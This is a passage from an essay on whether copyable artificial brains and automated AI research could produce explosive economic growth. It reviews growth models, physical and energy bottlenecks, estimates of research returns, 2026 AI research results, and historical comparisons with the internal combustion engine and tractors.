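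But even with all of this inventing, US growth has stayed at its usual 2% or so a year. It is therefore more useful to ask how much faster people and machines could remove bottlenecks than they have so far. If 2% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, automating half of them takes 35 years. At the 4% that Jones and Tonetti found for computers and software, it takes about 17 years. Doing it in five years would require about 14%.

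In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) replies directly with three reasons why the future rate might be higher. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. They treat ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development separately from everything else. They also use decades of past data to estimate how research works, which AI may already be changing. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

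He also proposes adding "digital workers" as a separate input that investors can expand. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can already replace a person completely at any task it can do, so digital workers would change the results only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if they improved faster. An artificial brain would meet at least the first condition. In Jones's example, a computer inverts matrices very quickly, but a human still has to decide which matrix to invert. An artificial brain could make that decision too. By definition, it would lack much of what makes today's AI a poor substitute for a whole worker, and the remaining weak links would mostly be physical.

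*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that once machines do all human tasks, it no longer matters how easily one task can substitute for another (σ). It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, with energy among the limits that come later. The reasoning is sound, but the date depends on general-purpose robots arriving around 2030.

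### Physical work and robots

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), by an AI researcher and an economist, divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical one. The intelligence sector includes anything that someone could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching are in the physical sector, however much thought they need. Better lesson plans help a teacher, for example, but someone still has to manage the class. Kording and Marinescu use "intelligence saturation" to mean that, past some point, more intelligence adds almost nothing because people and equipment are already working as well as they physically can.

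They note that computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. This is only moderate evidence for saturation, because people still had to do most of the thinking.

In the paper's main simulation, automating the intelligence sector first raises wages and then lowers them as people crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising until they level off. Moving office workers into physical jobs is the quickest way to expand physical work. They could drive, build and care for people, and artificial brains could guide them through unfamiliar tasks. Once everyone has moved, further growth in physical work needs robots.

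Robot prices have fallen much more slowly than the cost of computing. Kording and Marinescu cite an investment firm's figures that put the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025. The figures date from 2021, so the 2025 price is a forecast. A fivefold fall in 30 years means the price halved about every 13 years. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the cost of a given AI task, such as generating text, halves about every six months.

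Most industrial robots repeat a few movements in a fixed place. Bayesian Investor argues that this will soon change because robot software can now learn roughly as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing. The post cites two projects on robot dexterity and attributes most of the remaining delay to fairly ordinary hardware engineering. It also extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on intellectual tasks to physical ones. That extrapolation is doubtful given Moravec's paradox, which Jones and Tonetti rely on: tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. Jones also gives self-driving cars as an example of slow change, since driverless cars competed in a famous desert race in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

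Brain emulation might partly avoid the paradox. A successful emulation of an electrician would include the parts of the brain that control skilled hands. It would still need a body with good enough fingers and a sense of touch, and would have to get used to that body.

Making enough robots would also take time. Factories have roughly 4 to 5 million industrial robots, while the world has about 3.5 billion workers. Reaching one robot per worker would take nearly ten doublings, or about ten years if the number doubles every year and 19 if it doubles every two years. Neither rate is impossible. The car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year, which together weigh as much as nearly two billion 70-kilogram robots. Motors, gears and sensors would probably be harder to expand than the supply of metal. If artificial brains could design robot factories and run them with robots, doubling every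 year looks plausible after a slow start.

### Energy, materials, land and time

Energy could be a severe limit on emulations and a mild one on more efficient artificial brains. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so one emulated person, at the earlier estimate of 20,000 chips, would use 14 megawatts. 1.4 million emulations would use as much energy as all of humanity does now. An artificial brain that needed only 1 to 15 chips would use 0.7 to 10 kilowatts. A billion of them would use 0.7 to 10 terawatts, while the world now uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average.

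Chips will probably become more efficient, and people can expand the energy supply fairly quickly. The world's solar capacity passed one terawatt in 2022 and two in 2024, although panels produce only about a seventh of their rated power on average. If capacity kept doubling every three years, average output would reach ten terawatts around 2039. This growth is fast enough to support very rapid economic growth, but far too slow for an economy that doubles every month.

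A shortage of copper or some other metal could hold back growth for years without limiting how large the economy eventually becomes. Most of the elements in steel, glass and solar panels are abundant, and engineers often find substitutes when one becomes expensive. New mines, though, often take more than a decade to go from discovery to production, partly because of regulation and partly because of the time needed to drill, dig and build. Plentiful thinking could help find deposits and design mines faster, but it would do less to speed up the physical work.

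Land is the clearest example of an input that nobody can expand much. If land earns 5% of income and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 0.5, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output at most 20-fold. But history suggests that σ for farmland is higher than this over long periods. Output has grown enormously since 1800, while farmland's share of income has fallen sharply because farmers learned to grow more on each field. City centres and beaches are harder to replace. They would probably become very expensive, but most production could move elsewhere.

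Finally, some processes take a fixed amount of time. If a power station takes two years to plan and three to build, instant planning only shortens the project from five years to three. Robots working through the night and designers choosing faster methods could shorten construction too, but the remaining delays still matter a lot for the most extreme forecasts. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, and in Hanson's scenario the whole economy would double in that time. Experiments delay research in a similar way.

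## Whether more minds would speed up research

An artificial brain might design better artificial brains, whereas an internal combustion engine can drive a pump or a lorry but can't design a better engine. Artificial brains might also find substitutes for copper or cheaper ways to make robots. If research sped up enough, shortages of things like copper and robots would matter much less. How much artificial brains would speed up research is therefore probably the most important disagreement between the modest and extreme forecasts.

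### How quickly ideas accumulate

Growth economists often describe research with the equation

$$g = \theta\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, g is its yearly growth rate and S is the number of researchers. θ is a constant that converts research into growth. λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.75, doubling it raises the growth rate by only 68%. β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once people have found the easier ones. If β is 3, doubling A cuts the growth rate from a given number of researchers to an eighth.

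Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers. If λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, technology improves by a third of that, or about 1.3% a year.

Suppose artificial brains suddenly increase the number of researchers tenfold, and that number then resumes growing by 4% a year.

| Years after the jump | Growth of technology | Level of technology relative to no jump |
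|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 1.6 |
| 25 | 2.0% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| Eventually | 1.3% | 2.2 |

The last figure is 10^(λ/β), or the cube root of 10. Once investors had built the extra capital that better technology makes worthwhile, output would be about three times what it would otherwise have been. This is a very large increase in the level of output, but growth would then return to its old rate.

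A β of 3 is close to the best-known estimate for the US economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 3.1, and the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.4. According to the working paper, US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth was no higher. Growth per researcher had been falling by about 5% a year, while technology improved by about 1.5% a year. Dividing 5% by 1.5% gives a β slightly above 3.

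Estimates of β vary a lot between fields. For computer chips, β is only 0.2. Doubling the density of a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but density has grown by about 35% a year, so each researcher's contribution has fallen slowly relative to the progress made. Most estimates for crop yields are between 2.5 and 7.

The figure for the whole economy is fairly rough. It is based only on American research, although American firms also use foreign ideas, and its measure of research spending includes films and music. It also assumes that λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. This makes little difference in the long run, because the final level of technology depends only on the ratio of λ to β. A tenfold rise in researchers would multiply the level of technology by 2.1 instead of 2.2.

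The effect is far larger if the number of researchers keeps rising quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the effective number grew fivefold every year for a decade, technology would become around 50 times as advanced, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. So growth could be large even if returns to research diminish steeply.

### When growth would keep accelerating

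Growth can keep accelerating only if the number of researchers keeps growing. A richer economy could pay for more artificial researchers, just as manufactured workers could earn the money to build more of themselves.

Suppose a constant share of output goes to artificial researchers, so S rises in proportion to output. Let μ be the share of income earned by inputs that investors can't expand. In the standard model, better technology eventually raises output in proportion to A^(1/μ), because investors respond by adding more of everything else. Putting this into the equation for ideas gives

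$$g \propto A^{\lambda/\mu-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as technology improves if the exponent is positive, which requires

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} > \mu$$

With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth keeps accelerating if the inputs that investors can't expand earn less than a third of income. Whether they do depends on how much work machines have taken over:

- Today, investors can't manufacture people, who earn roughly 70% of income. The condition fails by a wide margin.
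- Suppose artificial brains did all the thinking, which earns about a third of income, while people still did the physical work. People would earn a little over a third, which is almost exactly at the threshold.
- If robots did the physical work too, the main fixed input would be land. It earns perhaps 5–10% of income, so the condition would hold easily.

This calculation assumes that income shares stay constant. Baumol's cost disease could raise the share of scarce inputs and so stop the acceleration. Still, the calculation helps explain why Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up the economy's transformation but might not cause it alone. If people still did all other work, μ would stay close to 70%.

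Nobody can yet test the condition in the wider economy, and simulations give very different results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which software research is fully automated, other sectors are only 5% automated, and output becomes infinite within six years. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, machines eventually take over every task, but infinite income is still about two centuries away. The difference seems to come mostly from assumptions about how fast machines take over the tasks that hold everything else back. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) traces the disagreement among economists to an even more basic assumption about whether AI contributes to producing knowledge at all.

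Software progress could accelerate before the rest of the economy does. If a new idea makes an AI program twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. S then rises in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1. This condition is much harder to meet than the one for a fully automated economy, but the difficulty of finding new ideas also seems to rise much more slowly in software.

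*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. For two of the three, the 90% interval includes values well below 1. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which implies that each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

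A λ of 1.4 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. If λ is really 0.75 and β is proportionally lower, so that their ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years. The ratio may also be too high, because the number of chips grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips.

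Some evidence suggests that AI has not yet met the condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures AI with an index that combines many benchmarks, and calculates that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by 9% a point.

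The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the shortfall is probably larger, but an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The condition could therefore hold fairly soon, at least for AI research.

### Duplicated work, chips and slow experiments

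Adding researchers can't make progress arbitrarily fast, though the equation assumes it can. Trammell (2026) argues this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat this several times.

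Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, would let more engineers work on it at once, but someone has to invent those tools first. If the tools improve as quickly as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, growth rises to a higher rate but doesn't keep accelerating. Trammell still expects an explosion, but economists have hardly studied how fast such tools improve.

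Duplication could be a particular problem for copies of a single brain, because they would tend to have the same good ideas and miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies would start with the same knowledge, so they could work together without years of training. An employer could reduce duplication by copying many different scientists, although each would need an expensive scan.

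The number of artificial researchers also depends on how much computing power each one needs. All the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 human emulations at the earlier estimate, compared with the roughly ten million researchers the world already has. More efficient AI could add far more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power as today's models. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a one-off increase of that many researchers would eventually raise the level of technology by roughly 6% to 180%.

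AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the effect of adding AI researchers depends heavily on whether more thinking can replace computing power. If it can't easily replace it, research effort has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are. The paper tested two models on data from four AI companies. Thinking replaced computing power fairly easily in one model, but not in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems.

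An upper limit could still allow very fast progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which unlimited AI researchers speed up software progress about 30-fold, which would fit ten years of progress into four months. That speedup corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.83. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives only a twofold speedup. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to choose between these values.

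Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the past progress in software might have come from better data and from a few inventions that help most at large scale. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests. Developers have also used up some of the easiest ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which they can discover only once.

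Some experiments take a long time. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a finished model without starting again. In biology, researchers may have to wait for cells to grow or for patients to recover.

Better thinking can make slow experiments more productive without making them faster. Suppose doctors test ten treatments in trials that last five years, and one works. If artificial brains chose better candidates and five worked, the same trials would produce five times as many treatments. But the gain could not exceed tenfold unless someone ran more trials or found a quicker way to test treatments, such as a reliable simulation of the body. More laboratories would help, but building them takes equipment, materials and skilled manual labor.

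Artificial brains would therefore speed up research in some fields far more than in others. Mathematics needs little besides thought, and a computer can check the result. Software needs chips, but many tests take minutes. Medicine and materials design need physical trials, and some parts of economics depend on events that nobody can repeat.

### What AI research achieved in 2026

The clearest progress has been in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked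 proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

The agents did about 100 years of continuous work in less than four days. This is good evidence that many artificial researchers can usefully work on one problem at the same time, although much of the agents' work may have been redundant. It is less clear how much of the method was new. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

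These results provide very little evidence about economic growth. A proof raises output only if somebody uses it to make something better or cheaper, and engineers could already design aircraft and pipelines without knowing whether the fluid equations break down. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields remains slow.

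*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI's ability to plan experiments, is somewhat closer to ordinary research. It used eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The AI model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, and *TasteVal* compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

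Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it typically needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. This estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, because it is based on only eight problems. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The best models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach a good answer, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

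Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the short time limit may be part of the reason. Most of the best work, by both people and models, combined known methods.

The problems were easier to work on than most real research because the researchers could quickly check their scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four is too small a sample to be confident in that result.

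TasteVal also didn't test whether AI can choose worthwhile problems, and Jones includes deciding which hypothesis to test among the tasks still left to people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two research proposals in AI safety. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but AI seems to be worse at choosing problems than at planning experiments.

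When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into an existing forecasting model, the chance of self-reinforcing AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it concerns the abilities of AI rather than the size of the economy. If β were 3 and AI made every field of research 2.3 times as productive overnight, the level of technology would eventually be only about 32% higher. A much larger effect on growth would require research productivity to keep rising quickly, including in fields where experiments take years and can't be run on a computer.

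## The comparison with the internal combustion engine

The internal combustion engine changed where people live, how they farm and how they travel, but it didn't noticeably raise the long-run growth rate of the US economy. If artificial brains had a similar effect, the modest forecasts would be about right. The comparison works fairly well for AI that helps people with part of their jobs, but badly for a cheap machine that can do whole jobs, because engines still needed people to operate them.

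### Who has made the comparison

The best-known version of the comparison is in Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2017 Harvard Business Review article, *The Business of Artificial Intelligence*. They grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internal combustion engine, and expected its effects to be on a similar scale. They wrote that the internal combustion engine led to cars, lorries, aircraft, chainsaws and lawnmowers, and later to out-of-town shops, new supply chains and suburbs. Economists still use the comparison. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the engine and AI as general-purpose technologies, and Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly the newest one.

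Brynjolfsson and McAfee were describing a much weaker machine than an artificial brain. In 2017 they thought general machine intelligence was still far away. They expected AI to take over one or two steps of a ten-step process, which would make the other steps more valuable for humans to do. They did not claim that the comparison with the engine would also apply to a machine that could do all ten.

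Nobody appears to have published this comparison for brain emulation, so applying it there means extending an argument about AI. The closest thing is a comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, where a reader wrote that horses and cars would be more relevant to emulation if engineers had built "horse emulations" before cars. Instead, the first car makers built a working vehicle without copying any of the horse's anatomy, which fits the earlier conclusion that other AI will probably undercut emulation in most jobs.

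Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, objects to the comparison on engineering grounds. He groups steam engines, petrol engines and electric motors together because they all turn a source of power into motion, but sees AI as an evolving set of useful computing techniques. He also says that a program simulating a rock isn't a rock. That matters little in economics, because although a simulated rock has no physical use, a simulated accountant's sums are as useful as a real accountant's. His first objection is more helpful, because two general-purpose technologies can affect growth very differently.

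Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about the history of technology, and much less about AI itself. Choosing the engine as the comparison reflects a view of that history, so we should check what the engine did and why economic growth stayed the same.

### What the engine changed

Nikolaus Otto built a practical four-stroke engine in 1876, and Karl Benz patented a car in 1886. Few people could afford one for the next 20 years. Ford launched the Model T at $850 in 1908, introduced a moving assembly line in 1913, and by the mid-1920s sold the car for less than $300. Americans had about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and more than 26 million in 1930. The number of lorries rose from about 10,000 in 1910 to 3.7 million in 1930. The Wright brothers used a small petrol engine for their first flight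 in 1903.

Tractors took longer to catch on. Companies began selling petrol tractors in 1902, but these weighed 9 to 14 tonnes, and American farmers had only about 1,000 in 1910, according to *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012). Ford's much smaller Fordson followed in 1917. It ploughed well, but it was too low and heavy for weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton, so farmers who bought one still needed horses. International Harvester solved this problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which had high ground clearance and small front wheels. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, let tractors work faster. By 1954 American farmers had 4.3 million tractors.

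The number of horses and mules on US farms fell from about 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Steckel and White calculated that a farm with 100 acres of crops had needed about seven of these animals, which ate the produce of 22 of those acres. The farm workforce also halved, from 12.1 million in 1910 to the equivalent of 6 million full-time workers in 1954, while the US population grew by 80%. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes how small market towns on the Plains almost ceased to exist as their customers left.

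Cars and lorries changed cities at least as much. About 7% of Americans lived in suburbs in 1910, 23% in 1950 and 50% in 2000. Trams and commuter railways had started the move to suburbs, but most later suburbs would have been impractical without cars.

The engine has also done a lot of harm. Road deaths in the US peaked at about 55,000 in 1972, and crashes still kill around 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Oil production has grown from about 400,000 barrels a day in 1900 to around 100 million, and road vehicles burn a little under half of it. This growth has made oil a source of wars and air pollution, and a major cause of climate change.

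US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year as the internal combustion engine spread. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), lists the engine among inventions that profoundly changed living standards but apparently did not change the long-run growth rate.

One reason is that mechanical power became plentiful without everything else becoming plentiful too. Americans now have about 280 million motor vehicles. If the average engine produces 150 horsepower, they can supply roughly 1,700 times as much power as the farm animals of the 1910s, counting one horsepower per animal. Output per person has grown only about tenfold since then. Most of the vehicles are parked at any moment, because people have a limited number of places to go and can drive only one vehicle at a time. This is quite good evidence that shortages of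 other things soon limit the gains from making a single input abundant.

### How historians measure a technology

The usual measure of what an older technology was worth is its social saving, the extra cost of doing without the technology and using the next best one, as a share of national income. Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, made the method famous in his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. In symbols,

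$$\text{social saving} = \frac{(c_0 - c_1)\,Q}{Y}$$

where Q is how much people use the technology, c₁ is its cost per unit, c₀ is the cost per unit of the next best alternative and Y is national income.

Suppose railways carry a million tonnes of grain for $10 a tonne, canals would charge $30, and national income is $1 billion. The social saving from railways is $20 million, or 2% of national income. This is an upper limit, because people would ship less grain at the higher price. If they shipped half as much, and demand fell steadily as the price rose, the loss without railways would be $15 million.

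Fogel compared railways with canals, rivers and wagons, and his results implied that railways added only about 1% to American national income in 1890, assuming people could have adapted to their absence by, for example, digging more canals. Many historians had thought that railways were indispensable to American growth, but Fogel took his results as support for the view that technological progress consists of many improvements, none of them very important alone.

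Other countries gained much more from railways, because a social saving depends as much on the alternative as on the technology. Steckel and White cite estimates of social savings of over 10% for railways in Mexico and Brazil. Mexico in particular had few navigable rivers, so the next best form of transport was often a mule.

For tractors, Steckel and White imagined that someone had removed every tractor and combine harvester from the US in 1954, along with the knowledge of how to make them. Farmers would have had to go back to horses and mules, but could have kept their modern seeds and fertilisers. To produce nearly the same amount of food, they would have needed 14.4 million workers instead of 6 million. The other 8.4 million would have had to come from jobs that paid $1.65 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, those workers would have earned about $27.8 billion, which is most of the total:

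| Effect of having no tractors in 1954 | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Extra farm workers | 27.8 |
| Lost crop exports | 1.0 |
| Crops no longer added to storage | 0.6 |
| Grazing land used to grow animal feed | 0.2 |
| Tractor fuel no longer needed | −0.4 |
| Total | 29.2 |

The US economy produced about $365 billion that year, so the social saving was 8%. In his separate history of the tractor, White puts the loss at almost 10% for 1955.

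The 8% is probably too high. Steckel and White assume that farms without tractors would have needed as many workers per acre in 1954 as in 1909, so they credit the tractor with all the labour that farmers saved in other ways, such as by using electric pumps and weedkillers. They also report an earlier estimate by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode that mechanisation had saved only 850,000 workers by 1944. That estimate mostly covers faster fieldwork and stops ten years earlier, but it is only a tenth of theirs. But the 8% also leaves out the higher yields that farmers got because tractors let them wait until a crop was ripe and then harvest it quickly.

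Even if the 8% is right, tractors had only a small effect on growth. US output per person doubled between 1910 and 1954, growing 1.6% a year. Without tractors, it would have grown 1.4% a year.

Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for the engine as a whole. White thinks the tractor rivals the car and the lorry in economic importance. If each of the three was worth 8%, and their benefits were separate, output would be about 28% higher than without any of them. This rough estimate suggests that the engine's effect was worth more than a decade of normal growth.

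Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian, used a different method in a 2004 paper on steam. Growth accounting estimates how much a technology adds to the growth of output per worker:

$$\text{contribution} = s_K\,g_K + s_Q\,g_A$$

Here s_K is the share of national income earned by steam engines and the equipment that depends on them, and g_K is the growth rate of that equipment per worker. The second term adds the productivity gains (g_A) in industries such as railways, weighted by their size (s_Q). If the equipment earns 2% of income and the amount per worker grows by 10% a year, the first term adds 0.2 percentage points to growth.

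Crafts found that steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after James Watt's improved engine. His estimates for 1830 to 1910 add up to a gain in output per worker of about a quarter.

The modest forecasts by Cowen and by the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey come to a gain of about a quarter over 25 to 50 years. That is similar to these rough estimates for the steam engine and the combustion engine, even though the economists were asked about a far more capable machine.

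In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and a handful of other inventions transformed American life between 1870 and 1970, and that nothing since has matched them. He estimates that total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 2014.

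The timing fits Gordon's argument, but many other things changed around 1970. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) estimated productivity growth in 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941. It found that growth was spread broadly across industries, and that Gordon's great inventions mattered, but less than he claimed. This supports a position between Fogel's view that growth came from many small improvements and Gordon's view that it came from a few large ones.

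### What these measures leave out

A social saving is the cost of getting the same results in the old way, but the old way could not produce some results at all. No number of horses could carry a donated heart 1,000 kilometres in time for a transplant. Out-of-town shops and most suburbs exist only because of motor vehicles, so the cost of making the same trips by horse and cart does not measure what the engine made possible.

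The method can also make a technology look more valuable than it was, because without it inventors would have worked harder on the alternatives. In 1900, American factories made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol ones. Without the petrol engine, people would probably have had better batteries decades earlier. Neither Fogel's method nor growth accounting normally subtracts deaths, pollution or the loss of a way of life.

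The effect of artificial brains would be even harder to measure in this way. Steckel and White had trouble with their estimate for 1954 because farming with horses would have raised the land needed for crops to 432 million acres, but the country had just under 400 million usable acres. They closed the gap by assuming that almost all exports except cotton were cancelled. If an economy had ten artificial workers for every human one, no such adjustment would be possible, because the people needed to replace the artificial workers would not exist.

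The next best alternative to emulation would probably be other AI rather than a human worker, so the social saving of emulation could be close to zero even in an economy that artificial brains had completely transformed.

### What 150 years of steady growth implies

The steady 2% growth rate has two common explanations. One is that even the greatest inventions add little to growth, in which case artificial brains may add little too. The other is that growth would have declined without them. Jones (2025) suggests the second in *AI and Economic Growth*. As ideas get harder to find, the economy needs "the next big idea" to stay on trend, and AI might be the idea that keeps growth at 2% for another 50 years.

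The two explanations are compatible, because a single invention can add little even if growth depends entirely on a steady supply of new ones. At 2% a year, income per person rises almost 20-fold in 150 years. Producing all of that growth would have taken about 36 inventions as valuable as the tractor, or one every four years. It would have taken two a year if each had been only as valuable as Fogel's railways.

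There is some direct evidence that growth would have faded. In Gordon's figures, productivity growth slowed after 1970 as the benefits of the older inventions ran out. In the calculation by Jones and Tonetti described earlier, most of the productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks. But both cases involve losing a whole stream of inventions. If only the engine had been missing, researchers might have found something else to work on.

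Syverson writes that past general-purpose technologies sped up productivity growth. This is mostly consistent with the steady 2% growth rate if the speed-ups were temporary. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a theory in which technologies such as the engine bring 20 to 30 years of strong growth as people adopt them, after which growth slows until the next one arrives. If the engine's benefits came to 28% and took 30 years to spread, they would have added about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth over those years. On a chart covering 150 years, that increase is easy to miss next to the Great Depression and the Second World War.

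Some people expected growth to accelerate, but it has stayed steady. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1904, when cars were still rare, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output. He later predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. US growth was about 2% in 2025, as it had been in his lifetime.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this record is a good reason to doubt that any given technology will cause explosive growth. They wouldn't expect it even from cheap fusion power, for example. But based on the growth models discussed earlier, they think AI that can do almost any job is an exception.

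This seems right for the historical record. Every technology in it left people as the main scarce input, and none greatly increased the supply of researchers. So the record is good evidence about fusion and about AI that assists people, but weak evidence about a cheap artificial brain. It also doesn't show that such a machine would speed up growth. The argument that it would depends on the models, which have their own problems.

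Jones reaches a similar conclusion. He says that his career studying the 2% trend biases him towards expecting it to continue, but he is still persuaded that AI will change the economy profoundly over 25 years. He treats continued growth of 2% as the worst case.

### Where the comparison holds

Both technologies depend heavily on complements. Cars needed paved roads, petrol stations, mechanics and traffic laws, and Congress didn't fund the interstate highway network until 1956, 70 years after Benz patented his car. Artificial brains would need chips, power stations and, for physical work, robots. Unlike an engine, an artificial brain could help design its own complements, but people or robots would still have to build them.

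The engine also shows that daily life can change enormously while growth stays ordinary. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, points out that growth of about 2% a year for 90 years was enough to go from covered wagons to rockets. At 20% a year, the same increase in income would take a decade. Someone who thinks artificial brains will be only as important as the engine may therefore still expect a change as large as the one their great-grandparents lived through.

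The engine's early years are a good guide to what would happen if artificial brains were expensive. Steam tractors existed from the 1870s, but they weighed over 13 tonnes, got stuck in mud and sometimes exploded. According to White, manufacturers made fewer than 2,000 of them a year in the 1890s, and the number of farm horses kept growing. Most employers would have as little use for an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour as a farmer with 50 muddy acres had for a steam tractor. Such an emulation might show what later machines could do, but it would not change the economy.

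### Where it fails

An engine replaces muscle, but someone still has to decide where to go. Suppose a haulage firm has ten lorries and ten drivers. Another ten lorries would add very little, because nobody would be free to drive them. If the firm could also buy ten artificial drivers, it could double its deliveries. Being able to buy workers as well as machines is the most important difference between the two technologies, and it is the source of the fast growth in models of copyable workers.

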